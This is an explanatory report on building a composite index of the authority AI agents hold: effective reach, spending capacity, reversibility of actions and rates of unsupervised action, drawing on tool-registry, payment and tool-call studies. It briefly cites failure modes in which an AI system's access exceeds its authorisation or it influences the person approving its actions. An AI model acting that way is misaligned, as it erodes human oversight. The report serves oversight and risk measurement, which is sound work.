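# Composite indices for scoring the real-world authority held by AI systems

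## What authority can an AI system hold, and why score it?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Its authority is what it can change in the world through the access, permissions and resources that people have given it. A composite index combines several indicators into one number by a stated rule, as the United Nations' Human Development Index does with life expectancy, schooling and income. An index of authority would measure how much authority people have given AI systems and show whether it is growing.

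Some people already give AI systems considerable authority. *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* (Duet, 2026) introduces two AI "managers": Mona, which runs a small café in Stockholm, and Luna, which operates a shop in San Francisco. Managing a shop involves spending the owner's money and making promises to suppliers. How much of this the owner lets Luna do depends on accounts, limits and approval rules, which testing the underlying model would not reveal.

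### Capability, autonomy and authority

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that "agent" has no standard definition. OpenAI stresses that the system completes tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that a large language model (LLM) directs its own steps and tool use. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more mechanical description, which suits measurement better. It describes an agent as an LLM, a "harness" (software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back) and a "scaffold" that connects the model to tools, memory and outside services. These parts run in a loop of planning, acting and observing. A tool is a function the agent can call to pull information from an outside source or push information to it. Pushing matters more for authority, because a tool that deletes customers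 from a database gives an agent far more authority than one that searches it.

Permission and authority also differ, at least in computer security. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), define permission as what a program may do to the objects it can access directly. Authority covers every effect the program can cause, including effects that run through other programs. In their example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file without permission. Similarly, an AI agent with no permission to release software has authority over the live product if an automatic process releases whatever code the agent saves.

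The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies that deploy agents, defines authority more narrowly as the set of permissions to read, write, execute, communicate or transact, plus any explicit power to make binding commitments. Authority in this sense is easier to record, since somebody had to grant each permission. The broader definition is closer to what people worry about, but working out that kind of authority exactly requires knowing how every connected program behaves. Miller and Shapiro explain that one can calculate only an outer bound on it from the permissions alone.

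A reasonable measure between the two would count permissions and the effects that follow from them, but leave out whatever a system might gain by breaking in somewhere. This exclusion has a drawback. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes, in its failure-mode analysis (2026), that a system's technical access may exceed its formal authorisation, and that a system may also influence the person who holds the right to decide. It therefore helps to distinguish granted authority (what people permit an agent to do) from exercised authority (what the agent does in practice).

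Two other words get mixed up with authority. Capability is what a system is able to do, whether or not anyone permits it. Autonomy is how far it acts without human direction or approval; *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of 30 agent products, uses the term in much this sense, for automation without a person in the loop. Each can move while the other two stay put. Take an agent that drafts replies to a retailer's customers:

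- The retailer swaps in a better model. Capability rises; the accounts and the approval rule are as before.
- The retailer lets replies go out without a click from staff. Autonomy rises, with the same model and the same accounts.
- The retailer connects the agent to the refund system, under the rule already in force for replies. Authority rises, and the model is no cleverer than it was yesterday.

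In the second case, the agent can make the same range of changes as before, but nobody can now stop a change before it happens, and many people would call that an increase in authority. A measure of authority therefore needs some term for unsupervised action, even though that term overlaps with autonomy.

### The four ingredients

**Breadth of access** is the range of systems, data and functions an agent can reach, and whether it can only read them or also change them. Counting the systems is not enough, because an agent may not have authority for everything a system lets it do. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a shared calendar, where access does not imply authority to cancel another person's meeting. Similarly, access to a code repository does not imply authority over passwords or the release of the software.

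**Reversibility** is how fully and quickly someone can restore the state before an action, and how much effort or money that takes. For example, someone can restore a deleted file from a backup but can't take back a message that a customer has read. Reid and colleagues particularly emphasise actions that reach outside the organisation. Once an agent has made a commitment to an outside party or sent it data, the organisation cannot undo the step alone, and recourse depends on how fast people or legal processes move. People who work with agents already seem to think about reversibility. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners, who cared about whether the system allowed an action and also whether they could undo it.

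**Controllable resources** are the money, computing power, equipment or other assets an agent can commit. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, consider an agent that books a holiday. The user could paste card details into the prompt and ask the agent to keep to a budget, but that budget holds only as long as the model behaves reliably and nobody tricks it. Alternatively, a booking service could store the card and enforce a spending limit itself. The user's request is the same in both cases, but only the enforced limit reduces the agent's authority.

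**The rate of unsupervised action** is the number of actions a system takes per unit of time without a person approving them beforehand. Reid and colleagues list as a risk factor that agents act faster, and in greater numbers, than human reviewers can meaningfully check. Requiring approval does not guarantee meaningful review. The World Economic Forum warns that checkpoints can turn into routine sign-offs at high volume.

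### How four things become one number

The builder of a composite index chooses indicators, normalises them (converts them to a common scale), gives each a weight, and aggregates them with a formula.

*Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on the security of agents that delegate work to other agents, contains a small example. It gives each resource, such as a file or a calendar, a "blast" score for how much is at stake when an agent can act on it. The chosen indicators are scope (how many people or systems an action affects), irreversibility and the sensitivity of the data. Each runs from 0 to 1. The default weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the formula is a sum. For one user's calendar entry and for a document shared by a team, the calculation goes:

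- Calendar entry: (0.4 × 0.1) + (0.4 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.14
- Team document: (0.4 × 0.4) + (0.4 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.6) = 0.40

The document's higher rank is much more reliable than the size of the gap between the two scores. The document is higher on all three indicators, so it would score above the calendar entry under any positive weights. The weights can change the ranking only when one item is higher on one indicator and lower on another. The scores do not show that the document is almost three times as dangerous, because the inputs are illustrative and the security proof in *Bounded Agents* needs only that the scores stay consistent along a chain of delegation.

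*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) represents authority as a vector, a list of separate dimensions, instead of combining them into one score. The dimensions include resources, scope of action, value limits, autonomy level, rights to delegate and approval requirements. Keeping them separate lets an operator lower an agent's spending limit without changing its analytical work. For controlling a particular agent, a vector seems better than a single number. The case for a single number has to rest on comparisons across many agents or across years, where nobody can read all the lists.

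### Three invented deployments

The following three agents are invented. They are simple on purpose.

| | Coding agent | Refund agent | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Reads, changes and deletes any file in one isolated code repository; no network connection | Reads customer orders; sends refunds and messages | Reads supplier invoices; prepares payments from the company's main account |
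| Reversibility | A backup restores everything within minutes | The company has to ask customers for the money back | The company has to ask suppliers for the money back |
| Resources | Computing time on one machine | Up to $200 per refund, with no limit on the number of refunds | The balance of the account |
| Unsupervised action | Hundreds of actions an hour | Every refund up to $200 | No payments: a person approves each one |

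Which of them holds the most authority?

The coding agent is the busiest and nobody watches it, so it would probably score highest on a measure of autonomy. Yet the worst it can do is wreck a repository that someone can restore within hours. It could do more harm if engineers copied its code into the company's product without reading it, because it would then have indirect authority over the product, as Bob had over the password file.

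The payments agent can reach the most money by far, but it cannot move any without approval, so its power depends on the approver. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists what a reviewer needs: adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. If the approver has all four, the agent is close to a clerk who fills in forms. But when an approver has ten minutes to clear 400 payments, the approval is a formality and the agent in effect controls the account.

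The refund agent has more authority than its $200 limit suggests, because the limit applies to each refund. At that limit, 500 wrong refunds in a day would cost $100,000. The agent has access to less money than the payments agent and acts less often than the coding agent, but it is the only one of the three that sends money out of the company without anyone checking.

The answer depends on what one counts most. Someone who cares about the sums within reach will pick the payments agent, and someone who cares about outside effects that no person checks will pick the refund agent. The team document was highest on all three of its ingredients, but no agent here is highest on all four, so the ranking depends on how the formula combines them.

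### What the score would belong to

The obvious unit to score is one agent, but it needs defining. The World Economic Forum has companies authorise an "agent solution" in a specific workflow. Several agents that work together count as one system, and the same technology in two workflows needs two authorisations. *When Agents Act Unwatched* would label classes of action, a finer unit, because one agent can perform both trivial and consequential actions.

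An organisation is harder to score than a single agent, partly because it gives AI more authority over some tasks than others. In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), one organisation ran autonomous agents that reverse-engineered and modernised old software, while people kept firm control of high-stakes architectural decisions, so an average score would describe neither practice. Adding up the authority of individual agents can also overstate the total. Ten agents that can all spend from the same $10,000 account control $10,000 between them, not $100,000. Permissions do not add up along a chain of agents either. Under the World Economic Forum's rule, an agent called by another agent may do only what both have permission to do.

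One could also score the underlying model. The AI Agent Index website reports that most of the 30 products it covers rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. A model has no accounts or budget of its own, so its score would have to be the combined authority of everything built on it. The World Economic Forum notes that a flaw in one model can spread through all of an organisation's agents at once, which makes this total worth knowing. But it measures how concentrated authority is, and is little help in judging whether any single deployment is well run.

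The total authority held by AI systems across an economy also depends on the number of agents, so it could double in a year even if no individual agent gained any permissions.

### What existing figures leave out

The figures people usually cite about AI do not measure its authority. Capability tests record what a system manages to do in a test environment. Lassiter and Bent sort the existing methods for evaluating agents under five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence. The list does not include what the agent is permitted to do. Standard technical documents describe a model, a system or an agent, and the World Economic Forum finds that none of them helps a company track levels of authority for a given use.

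Adoption figures count users. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, but this figure counts someone who asks for a recipe the same as someone whose agent pays suppliers. A survey of large US companies by PYMNTS, a business news and research outlet, shows how far adoption and authority can diverge. It found that 89% of enterprises used agentic AI, but 78% would limit agents to reading company directories, and only 20% would let them complete tasks with approval or act independently. The survey usefully asks about permission, but the answers concern what executives would allow, which may differ from what their systems can already do, and the 20% figure does not separate the refund agent from the payments agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) concedes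 that "surprisingly little" is known about actual use.

Several instruments cover parts of an AI system's authority. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, propose an inventory of what a deployed agent can access, remember, change and delegate, along with a risk score that has no separate input for money, reversibility or speed. *Recursive Governance* (2026) scores an agent on its potential harm, degree of autonomy and tools, so resources and reversibility fall under a single judgement about harm. *Bounded Agents* includes irreversibility, but its blast score omits budgets and the pace of action. The World Economic Forum's profile is the closest in content, with permissions, spending limits, rate limits and a register of which consequential actions are reversible, but it does not turn them into a number. No established index appears to combine permissions, resources, reversibility and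 speed for the economy as a whole.

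## How can access and controllable resources be measured?

Access and resources leave records, which makes them easier to measure than reversibility or supervision. A company can list the permissions it has given an agent and look up the balance of the account the agent pays from. But a list of permissions usually understates what the agent can reach, and payment records can greatly overstate how much money it controls.

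### From permissions to effective reach

Take an invented support agent at a small software company. The company has given it two permissions: it can write tickets in the support system, and it can open and save files in a folder of scripts. Three other arrangements in the company extend what it can do:

- A scheduler runs every script in the folder each night, using an account that can change the customer database. If the agent saves a script, the script runs with that account's credentials.
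- The scheduler's account belongs to a "reporting" group, whose members can all read the sales archive. Nobody granted the account this access individually; it comes with the role. A script could copy the archive into the folder, where the agent can open it.
- A second agent reads tickets and issues credits in the billing system. The support agent can write a ticket that asks for a credit.

An agent's effective reach is the number of systems it can read or change, directly or through other accounts, programs and agents. This agent has direct access to two systems and an effective reach of five. It can change four of them and read the fifth.

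To calculate reach, an analyst maps systems, accounts and programs, drawing an arrow from A to B wherever control of A gives some way to read or change B. The analyst then starts from the agent's direct permissions and follows the arrows until they lead to nothing new. The result is an outer bound of the kind Miller and Shapiro describe, because some arrows are less certain than others. The scheduler runs any script it finds, but the billing agent might refuse the credit, so it makes sense to mark which arrows work automatically and which depend on somebody else's decision.

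The map also shows how a control changes the agent's reach. If the company enforced the World Economic Forum's rule for agents that call each other, a ticket could trigger a credit only if the support agent itself had permission to issue one. That would remove the billing system from the map and reduce the reach to four. If an administrator gave the reporting group access to payroll, the reach would rise by one even though nobody had changed the agent or its settings. A company that measures reach only when it deploys an agent would miss that increase.

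### Why the number of tools misleads

Counting an agent's tools is much less work than drawing such a map, but it can rank two agents in the wrong order. Suppose one agent has fifty tools, each of which looks up a different table in the same product catalogue. Another has a single tool, a browser logged in to its owner's email, bank and cloud storage. The agent with one tool can do nearly anything its owner could do from a web page, while the other can only read one system.

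Stein (2026) notes in *How are AI agents used?* that ChatGPT can access a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool with the user's login, or a code-execution tool with an access token. Removing the Drive tool but leaving the browser logged in would shorten the list of tools without reducing the agent's access.

General tools aren't always powerful, though. The coding agent in the first section's comparison can run any code, but it has no network connection, so it can reach only one repository. To measure the access a browser or code-execution tool provides, one has to check which credentials it holds and which network it can use.

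### What public tools reveal

Outsiders can't measure effective reach, because that requires a view from inside the organisation. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, instead studied 177,436 tools that developers have published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside software. An MCP server is a small program that gives an agent access to something, such as a calendar, a database or a browser, through one or more tools.

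Stein gathered 73,338 candidate servers from GitHub, where developers share code, and from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. Removing duplicates, documentation and unrelated code left 19,388 servers. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then sorted their tools into three classes. Perception tools read data, as an internet search does. Reasoning tools analyse data or plan, as a calculator does. Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone.

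The model also labelled servers as narrow or general. A narrow server connects to a constrained environment, such as one company's service, and a general server gives access to the web or a whole computer. General tools made up 14% of published tools but 45% of downloads, which is another reason not to count every tool equally.

Action tools rose from 27% of usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers published by registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. Stein attributes the rise mainly to general tools for operating browsers and computers. If so, most of the growth came from the tools whose reach is hardest for outsiders to determine.

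Stein measured "usage" by downloads and had no record of what agents did afterwards. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy has data on actual tool calls, but only from Anthropic's own products. Stein had download figures for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. These figures leave out servers that run remotely and the ready-made connectors that people switch on inside a chatbot, and Stein warns that they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The calculation also counts one installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. A server with twenty tools for clicking and typing and five for reading the screen would add twenty action "uses" per installation, even if the agent only read the screen. Some of the rise to 65% could therefore come from popular servers that split their actions into many small tools, so the direction of the trend seems more trustworthy than its size.

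The labels also vary in quality. Human experts who classified a sample agreed with the model 81% of the time on the perception, reasoning and action labels, but only 72% of the time on the narrow and general labels, which matter more for measuring reach.

A count of tools also becomes less informative as tools get easier to make. The number of public tools grew about 36-fold between January 2025 and February 2026. Over the same period, the share of new servers with traces of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6% to 62%. If a coding agent writes ten overlapping tools, the count rises by ten, but agents may not gain access to anything new.

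#### Rating the stakes

To estimate how much the tools matter, Stein used O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the tasks they involve. O\*NET includes a score from 0 to 100 for each occupation, based on workers' survey answers about how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances. Stein matched each tool to a task, then to an occupation that involves that task. Occupations scoring below 50 count as low stakes, those from 50 to 75 as medium and those above 75 as high.

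Most action tools fell in the middle, with occupations such as computer systems administration. Software and other IT work accounted for 67% of all tools and 90% of server downloads. The 90% is probably a bit high for agents in general, because the download figures come from sites programmers use. The share was about 80% in Smithery's own usage counts.

O\*NET ratings come from an existing survey, so using them avoids the need to create a severity score for each of 177,436 tools. But each tool gets the rating of the occupation it belongs to, whatever part of the job it does. Stein found that medical tools process images and don't authorise prescriptions, but a rating by occupation would give both kinds of tool the same score. The ratings could serve as a first sort, after which someone would need to check what the high-rated tools do.

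Finance had many more action tools than the overall pattern would predict for its stakes. This finding came from a trial monitoring project between the AI Security Institute and UK financial authorities, including the Bank of England. Stein counted 47 public MCP servers that could execute payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. Many of the new tools handle cryptocurrencies, where there are fewer ways to reverse a payment. Stein suggests that regulators use such counts as an early sign to decide whom to interview and what usage data to request. The counts can't serve as much more than that, because a payment tool connected to an empty wallet counts the same as one connected to a company's main account.

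### Money, computing time and machines

Spending limits, account balances, computing quotas and physical equipment need separate entries in any record. A spending limit caps how much an agent may pay, per payment or over a period. A balance is the money in the account at a given moment. A computing quota caps processor time or cloud spending, and it matters beyond its cost because an agent may be able to use it to start more agents. Physical equipment is the hardest to measure in a common unit. The purchase price of a drone or a laboratory robot is a poor guide to the harm it could do, so a record should probably state what the machine can do and where it can move.

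For money, the most an agent could commit in a day is the smallest of three amounts:

- the balance, plus any automatic top-up
- the daily limit, if there is one
- the limit per payment, multiplied by the number of payments the agent can make in a day

Suppose a hypothetical research agent buys data from online services. It can spend up to $1 per query and make 5,000 queries a day, and its wallet holds $300. It normally spends $4 a day, but it has no daily spending limit, so it could spend up to $300 in a day. If its owner lets the wallet refill from the company account, that maximum rises to $5,000, assuming the account has enough money, even though the $1 limit per query hasn't changed.

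All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The $5,000 is the relevant figure for anyone worried that an attacker might take over the agent, because the attacker won't stick to the agent's normal behavior. The $4 better shows how much business the company has actually handed over.

It is debatable whether an agent's account balance belongs in the measure. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* treats balances and available computing power as matters of feasibility, which determine whether an action can go through but not whether the agent may take it. The advantage is that an agent's authority doesn't rise whenever a customer pays an invoice. However, an agent with a $10,000 limit would have the same authority whether its account was empty or full. Recording the limit and the balance separately avoids having to choose.

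### What agents spend

The best public data on agents' payments come from x402, a protocol that lets software pay for things over the web. A program requests some data, and the server replies with a price. The program signs a payment in a stablecoin (a digital currency tied to the dollar). A "facilitator" then submits it to a blockchain and covers the network fee. Blockchains are public, so researchers can count every payment.

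Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 11.64 million x402 payments on the Base network in the 30 days to early August 2026. The payments totaled $639,049, an average of 5.5 cents each. The 16,892 buyers spent an average of about $38 each over that period.

But Jin and colleagues' checks establish only that a payment took place. The buyer and seller could be the same person, and the buyer needn't be an AI agent. Two other studies tried to deal with these problems.

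Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from September 2025 to June 2026. They traced where each wallet's money came from and where it went, then asked whether the money ever reached somebody outside the payer's own group of wallets. By number of payments, the results were:

- 21% were fictitious. Either a wallet paid itself, or the money provably never left a closed group of wallets.
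- 64% were internal. The payer and the recipient belonged to the same linked group, usually because one source had funded the wallets.
- 15% reached a recipient outside any group that the researchers could identify.

An internal payment is not necessarily fraudulent, since a company that holds wallets for many customers could produce the same pattern from real demand. This is partly why the estimate of independent spending is so wide. At most $20.3 million was not provably fictitious, and only $187,861, or 0.4% of the total, demonstrably reached a service listed in the protocol's public catalogue.

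Payment totals can exaggerate the resources that agents control. In one case, an operator put in $10,000 and spread money over 337 wallets in amounts of $40 or $50. Those wallets then made 31.6 million payments to a central wallet, which received $415,765 and sent 98% of it back to the original funder. Because the same dollars circulated repeatedly, adding up the payments would overstate the agents' resources by a factor of about forty, if the wallets belonged to agents at all.

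Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, estimates how much of the money in x402 payments comes from AI agents. Hodge started with $52.7 million of payments on three networks since May 2025. Removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. A permissive test then counted any payer that made small payments of varying size as an agent. A strict test also required activity over several months, plus either an entry in a public registry of agents or payments to more than one seller. Agents accounted for 7.5% of the remaining money (roughly $1.9 million) under the permissive test and 0.6% (roughly $150,000) under the strict test.

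The strict figure is close to the $187,861 from Ling and colleagues, but neither confirms the other, because the strict figure covers payers that behave like agents and theirs covers sellers with a name. Hodge's tests could also mistake an agent that buys from one service at a fixed price for an ordinary script, or a script with varied purchases for an agent. The blockchain doesn't record whether an AI decided to pay, so nobody has verified any of this volume as agents' spending.

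Headline totals depend even more on which payments are included. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counts all payments on five networks that use the same type of signature as x402. These totaled $2.59 billion in August 2026, but 88% of the money went through a single contract for moving funds between blockchains, which has nothing to do with agents. Visa, working with the data firm Artemis, excluded test payments and payments between linked parties, and counted $15.0 million for x402 from the protocol's launch in May 2025 to April 2026. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its own totals give an average of about 14 cents.

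Apart from Bitquery's total, these figures largely describe small payments between programs. Visa distinguishes these from purchases an agent makes for a person, such as a flight, which mostly run over ordinary card networks. x402 data doesn't include those purchases, and it wouldn't include the refund agent or the payments agent from the first section. The public record is therefore most detailed for the smallest payments.

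### The limits people set

There seems to be no comparable public data on agents' spending limits, computing quotas or equipment. A blockchain records what a wallet paid and what it holds, but not a limit such as "no more than $50 a day" if the owner enforces it elsewhere. Surveys such as the one by PYMNTS cover what executives would allow, but not the amounts. Researchers can therefore roughly estimate what some agents spend, but not what agents in general could spend.

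If someone did collect limits, a limit per payment would be nearly useless on its own. Bitquery followed one wallet on Base that made 13.2 million purchases in 52 days, or about one every third of a second. At roughly 0.7 cents each, they came to around $92,000. A limit of one dollar per payment would have stopped none of the typical purchases. Hodge similarly argues that monitoring controls designed for people miss these payments, because they fall below nearly every threshold for value and above nearly every threshold for number. A useful survey would have to record the limit per payment, the limit per day and whether the account refills itself.

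### Recording authority before scoring it

The authority vector in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* offers a format for keeping these items separate. The first of its eleven parts lists actions, and the other ten describe the conditions under which the agent may take them. The listed actions are "consequential", meaning that they change a resource or have some other material effect outside the agent. Any action not on the list is forbidden.

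Here is how one might fill it in for the refund agent, with details invented where the first section gave none:

| Part | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Send a refund; send a message |
| Resources | Customer orders; the refund account |
| Scope | Orders from the retailer's own shop |
| Value limits | $200 per refund; no daily limit |
| Autonomy level | Acts without a person |
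| Delegation rights | None |
| Human approval | Not required up to $200 |
| Execution environment | The customer-service system |
| Operating constraints | Orders less than 90 days old |
| Obligations | Log every refund |
| Period of validity | Three months, then renewal |

The format allows some comparisons without weights. One agent has no more authority than another if it is no more permissive in any part. A refund agent with a $100 limit and otherwise identical entries has less authority than this one. But a refund agent with a $500 limit and a person who approves each refund is more permissive in one part and less in another. The paper calls such cases incomparable, and to rank them somebody has to decide how much approval is worth in dollars.

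The framework also keeps two vectors for each agent. One is the ceiling the owner declares, and the other, which the paper calls effective authority, is how much of that ceiling the system finds justified by current evidence. For example, suppose a company tested a trading agent in calm markets. If prices then swing wildly, those tests no longer apply, and the system might cut the agent's trading limit or require approval, although neither the agent nor the owner's ceiling has changed. A vector therefore needs a date. A standing permission can also overstate what an agent can do in practice, because individual actions may face further checks. In the paper's illustration, an agent with a $10,000 limit per order still has to wait if an $8,000 order lacks a required compliance clearance.

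Effective authority in this sense can never exceed what the owner declared, but effective reach often will. The support agent's owner, for example, would have declared tickets and scripts but had no reason to mention the customer database or the billing system. The vector has an entry for delegation rights, but the paper leaves actions that are individually authorised but harmful in combination for future work. Its prototype covers only trading with a simulated broker, so it is unclear how well the eleven parts fit a hospital or a warehouse.

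For measurement, the vector would therefore also need to include: the systems within effective reach, marked by whether the agent can read or change them; the current balance and any automatic top-up; the most the agent could commit in a day; and the amount it usually commits. For the research agent, the last two would be $5,000 and $4.

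## How can reversibility and unsupervised action be measured?

Evaluators have to measure reversibility by trying to undo an agent's actions, and supervision by finding out what people do when the agent asks for approval, because an account's settings don't show either. For example, permission to make payments covers both a transfer to the company's own savings account, which staff can reverse in a minute, and a transfer to a stranger, which they may never get back. The permission also doesn't show whether anyone checks a payment before it goes out.

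### What an undo involves

A useful record of an undo includes who has to cooperate, as well as the extent, time and cost of restoration. The examples below use invented but ordinary details to show how these four entries might look for some common actions.

| Action | Share restored | Time | Cost | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to a file under version control, which keeps every earlier version | All | Seconds | Almost none | Nobody |
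| Email that a customer has read | None, though a correction may help | Minutes for the correction | Perhaps the customer's trust | The customer |
| Bank transfer of $5,000 to the wrong supplier | Anything from nothing to $5,000 | Days or weeks | Staff time, possibly legal fees | The banks and usually the supplier |
| Deletion of an order database with a backup every midnight | Everything up to midnight | Hours | Staff time and lost sales | A database administrator |

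The share of records restored can be a misleading measure of reversibility. Suppose the database holds five years of orders and the agent deletes it at 3 p.m. The backup lacks the last fifteen hours. If orders arrive at a steady rate, it restores more than 99.9% of the records, but the missing ones are the orders that customers are still waiting for.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever the agent acts for must be able to restore it without anyone else's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The email fails the third condition, and the database fails the first for everything since midnight.

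Waghmare and Sufi turn these conditions into five classes:

- R0: the action changes nothing.
- R1: the agent's side can restore the earlier state exactly.
- R2: a known further step, such as a refund, reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost.
- R3: recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort.
- R4: nobody can recall the action or make up for it.

The file edit would be R1 and the email R4. The transfer would probably be R3, and so would the database, since an administrator has to restore it. The classes only give an order, so R4 does not mean twice as bad as R2.

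### Testing the undo

Waghmare and Sufi also tested undo procedures, several of which destroyed other people's work. In one test, an agent edited a paragraph and a colleague later edited a different one. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original file exactly but erased the colleague's edit. A merge that compared both versions with the original removed only the agent's change. When the agent and the colleague had edited the same line, the merge stopped and left the file as it was.

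Databases had a similar problem. In one test, an agent created a table and another user added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look as it had at the start, but also erased the other user's row. In another test, the agent's tool made each change permanent before it returned, so a later "rollback" command had nothing to undo. Restoring saved copies of the old values solved this, unless someone had changed the same row in the meantime.

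Even for an action as simple as closing a browser tab, reversibility depended on the browser and the type of text field. Reopening the tab recovered an unsaved draft from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three recovered a draft from a rich-text editor.

These were small tests of hand-picked cases, so they show how an undo can fail but not how often it does. They suggest adding a fifth entry to the record for how much legitimate later work survives the undo. They also suggest that the record needs a date, since an edit that is easy to reverse after a minute may be hard to reverse after a week of other people's changes.

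Labelling tools takes far less work than testing them all, but the labels don't look reliable yet. Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools on 20 MCP servers and puts 115 of them, or 21%, in R4. MCP tools can carry hints from their developers, such as "read-only" or "destructive". For 118 of the 481 tools with comparable hints, the hints and the registry gave different classes. Sufi then rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. Of those ratings, 75 matched the registry and 67 were higher. Much of the disagreement was about who would be able to carry out the recovery and whether to count outsiders who might notice a change.

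*POLAR* (2026), a system that screens agents' actions, scores reversibility on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of using classes. An action with a true inverse gets its full weight. An action that can only be compensated for gets its weight times one minus a loss, so a weight of 1 and a loss of 0.2 give 0.8. An action with an external side effect scores 0. This scale allows finer comparisons than classes, but somebody still has to choose the loss value.

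Data on the time and cost of recovery would help with that choice, but little seems to exist. One can always delete part of an agent's context, as *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out, but whether one can undo a change in the world depends on the action. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27. Mechanisms that undo an outside effect, such as a payment, were even rarer.

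### Reversible once, irreversible in bulk

Suppose an agent merges duplicate records in a customer database. The system keeps a log for four weeks, and an employee can use it to separate two customers merged by mistake in 15 minutes, so any single merge is reversible.

One night the agent wrongly merges 10,000 pairs. An employee working full time can separate 32 pairs a day, or 640 in the twenty working days before the log expires. The other 9,360 merges are permanent unless the company finds more staff or writes a program to separate them. The number of actions people can undo is roughly their repair speed multiplied by the time available, and an agent can easily take more actions than that.

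*POLAR* partly addresses this by adding up the losses over a sequence of actions. A sum would still give every merge the same weight, even though here the first 640 mistakes took up some staff time and the rest resulted in the loss of the data.

Actions that pose little risk separately can also cause harm together. Reading a confidential file changes nothing, and sending a message may be routine, but an agent that does both can leak the file. In Waghmare and Sufi's software, once an agent has read data in a session, any action that could send data outside counts as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied this rule to recorded test runs, including 29 in which they could link a successful attack to a particular action. The rule would have required approval for that action in all 29 cases, while a simple distinction between reading and writing would have required it in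 18. All 11 extra cases depended on treating visits to web pages as a way to leak data.

### Anthropic's million tool calls

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy has figures on both reversibility and supervision. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, from the company's public API, which other businesses use to build Claude into their products. Claude read each call with its context and scored it from 1 to 10 for both risk and autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant no consequences if something went wrong, and a 10 meant possible substantial harm. Agents that followed explicit instructions got low autonomy scores, and agents that worked independently got high ones.

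The researchers grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, which seems low for an agent that spends money on its own. Anthropic couldn't tell whether those trades were real or simulated.

80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

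That 0.8% is about 8,000 calls. The share is the chance that a randomly chosen call is irreversible, and it can fall while the number of irreversible calls rises. If the number of calls grew tenfold and the irreversible share halved, a sample drawn at the same rate would contain about 40,000 irreversible calls. An index built on the share would show a 50% improvement, even though customers, suppliers and others would be living with five times as many irreversible actions. The 8,000 covers only the sample, so finding the number per day would require the total volume of calls.

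The share also depends on how much reversible work surrounds each irreversible step. An agent that edits files 499 times and then emails a customer has an irreversible share of 0.2%. If a better model needs only 99 edits, the share rises to 1%, although it still sends one email. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and Anthropic notes that the sample overrepresents work with many repeated steps, such as file edits. This probably lowers the 0.8% figure.

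Waghmare and Sufi put 21% of tools in their irreversible class, while Anthropic found few irreversible calls. The two studies define irreversibility differently, and they also measure different things, tools in one case and calls in the other. An agent may have a tool that deletes accounts and hardly ever use it.

The study also covers only one provider, from late 2025 to early 2026, and Claude made the classifications. Anthropic checked them against internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented its staff from reading customers' data. In those checks, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported a person when there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. If they are, at least 27% of the calls, or about 270,000, had no recorded human involvement, though a customer's staff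 might have reviewed some of the results later.

Claude also judged each call in isolation, because Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one session. The agent that merged 10,000 pairs of customers would therefore appear to have taken 10,000 small, reversible actions.

### Proxies for unsupervised action

If an agent takes 200 actions an hour and a person approves 50 of them beforehand, its rate of unsupervised action is 150 an hour. It makes sense to count only actions that change something, because otherwise an agent that reads a lot of files would look more powerful than one that pays suppliers.

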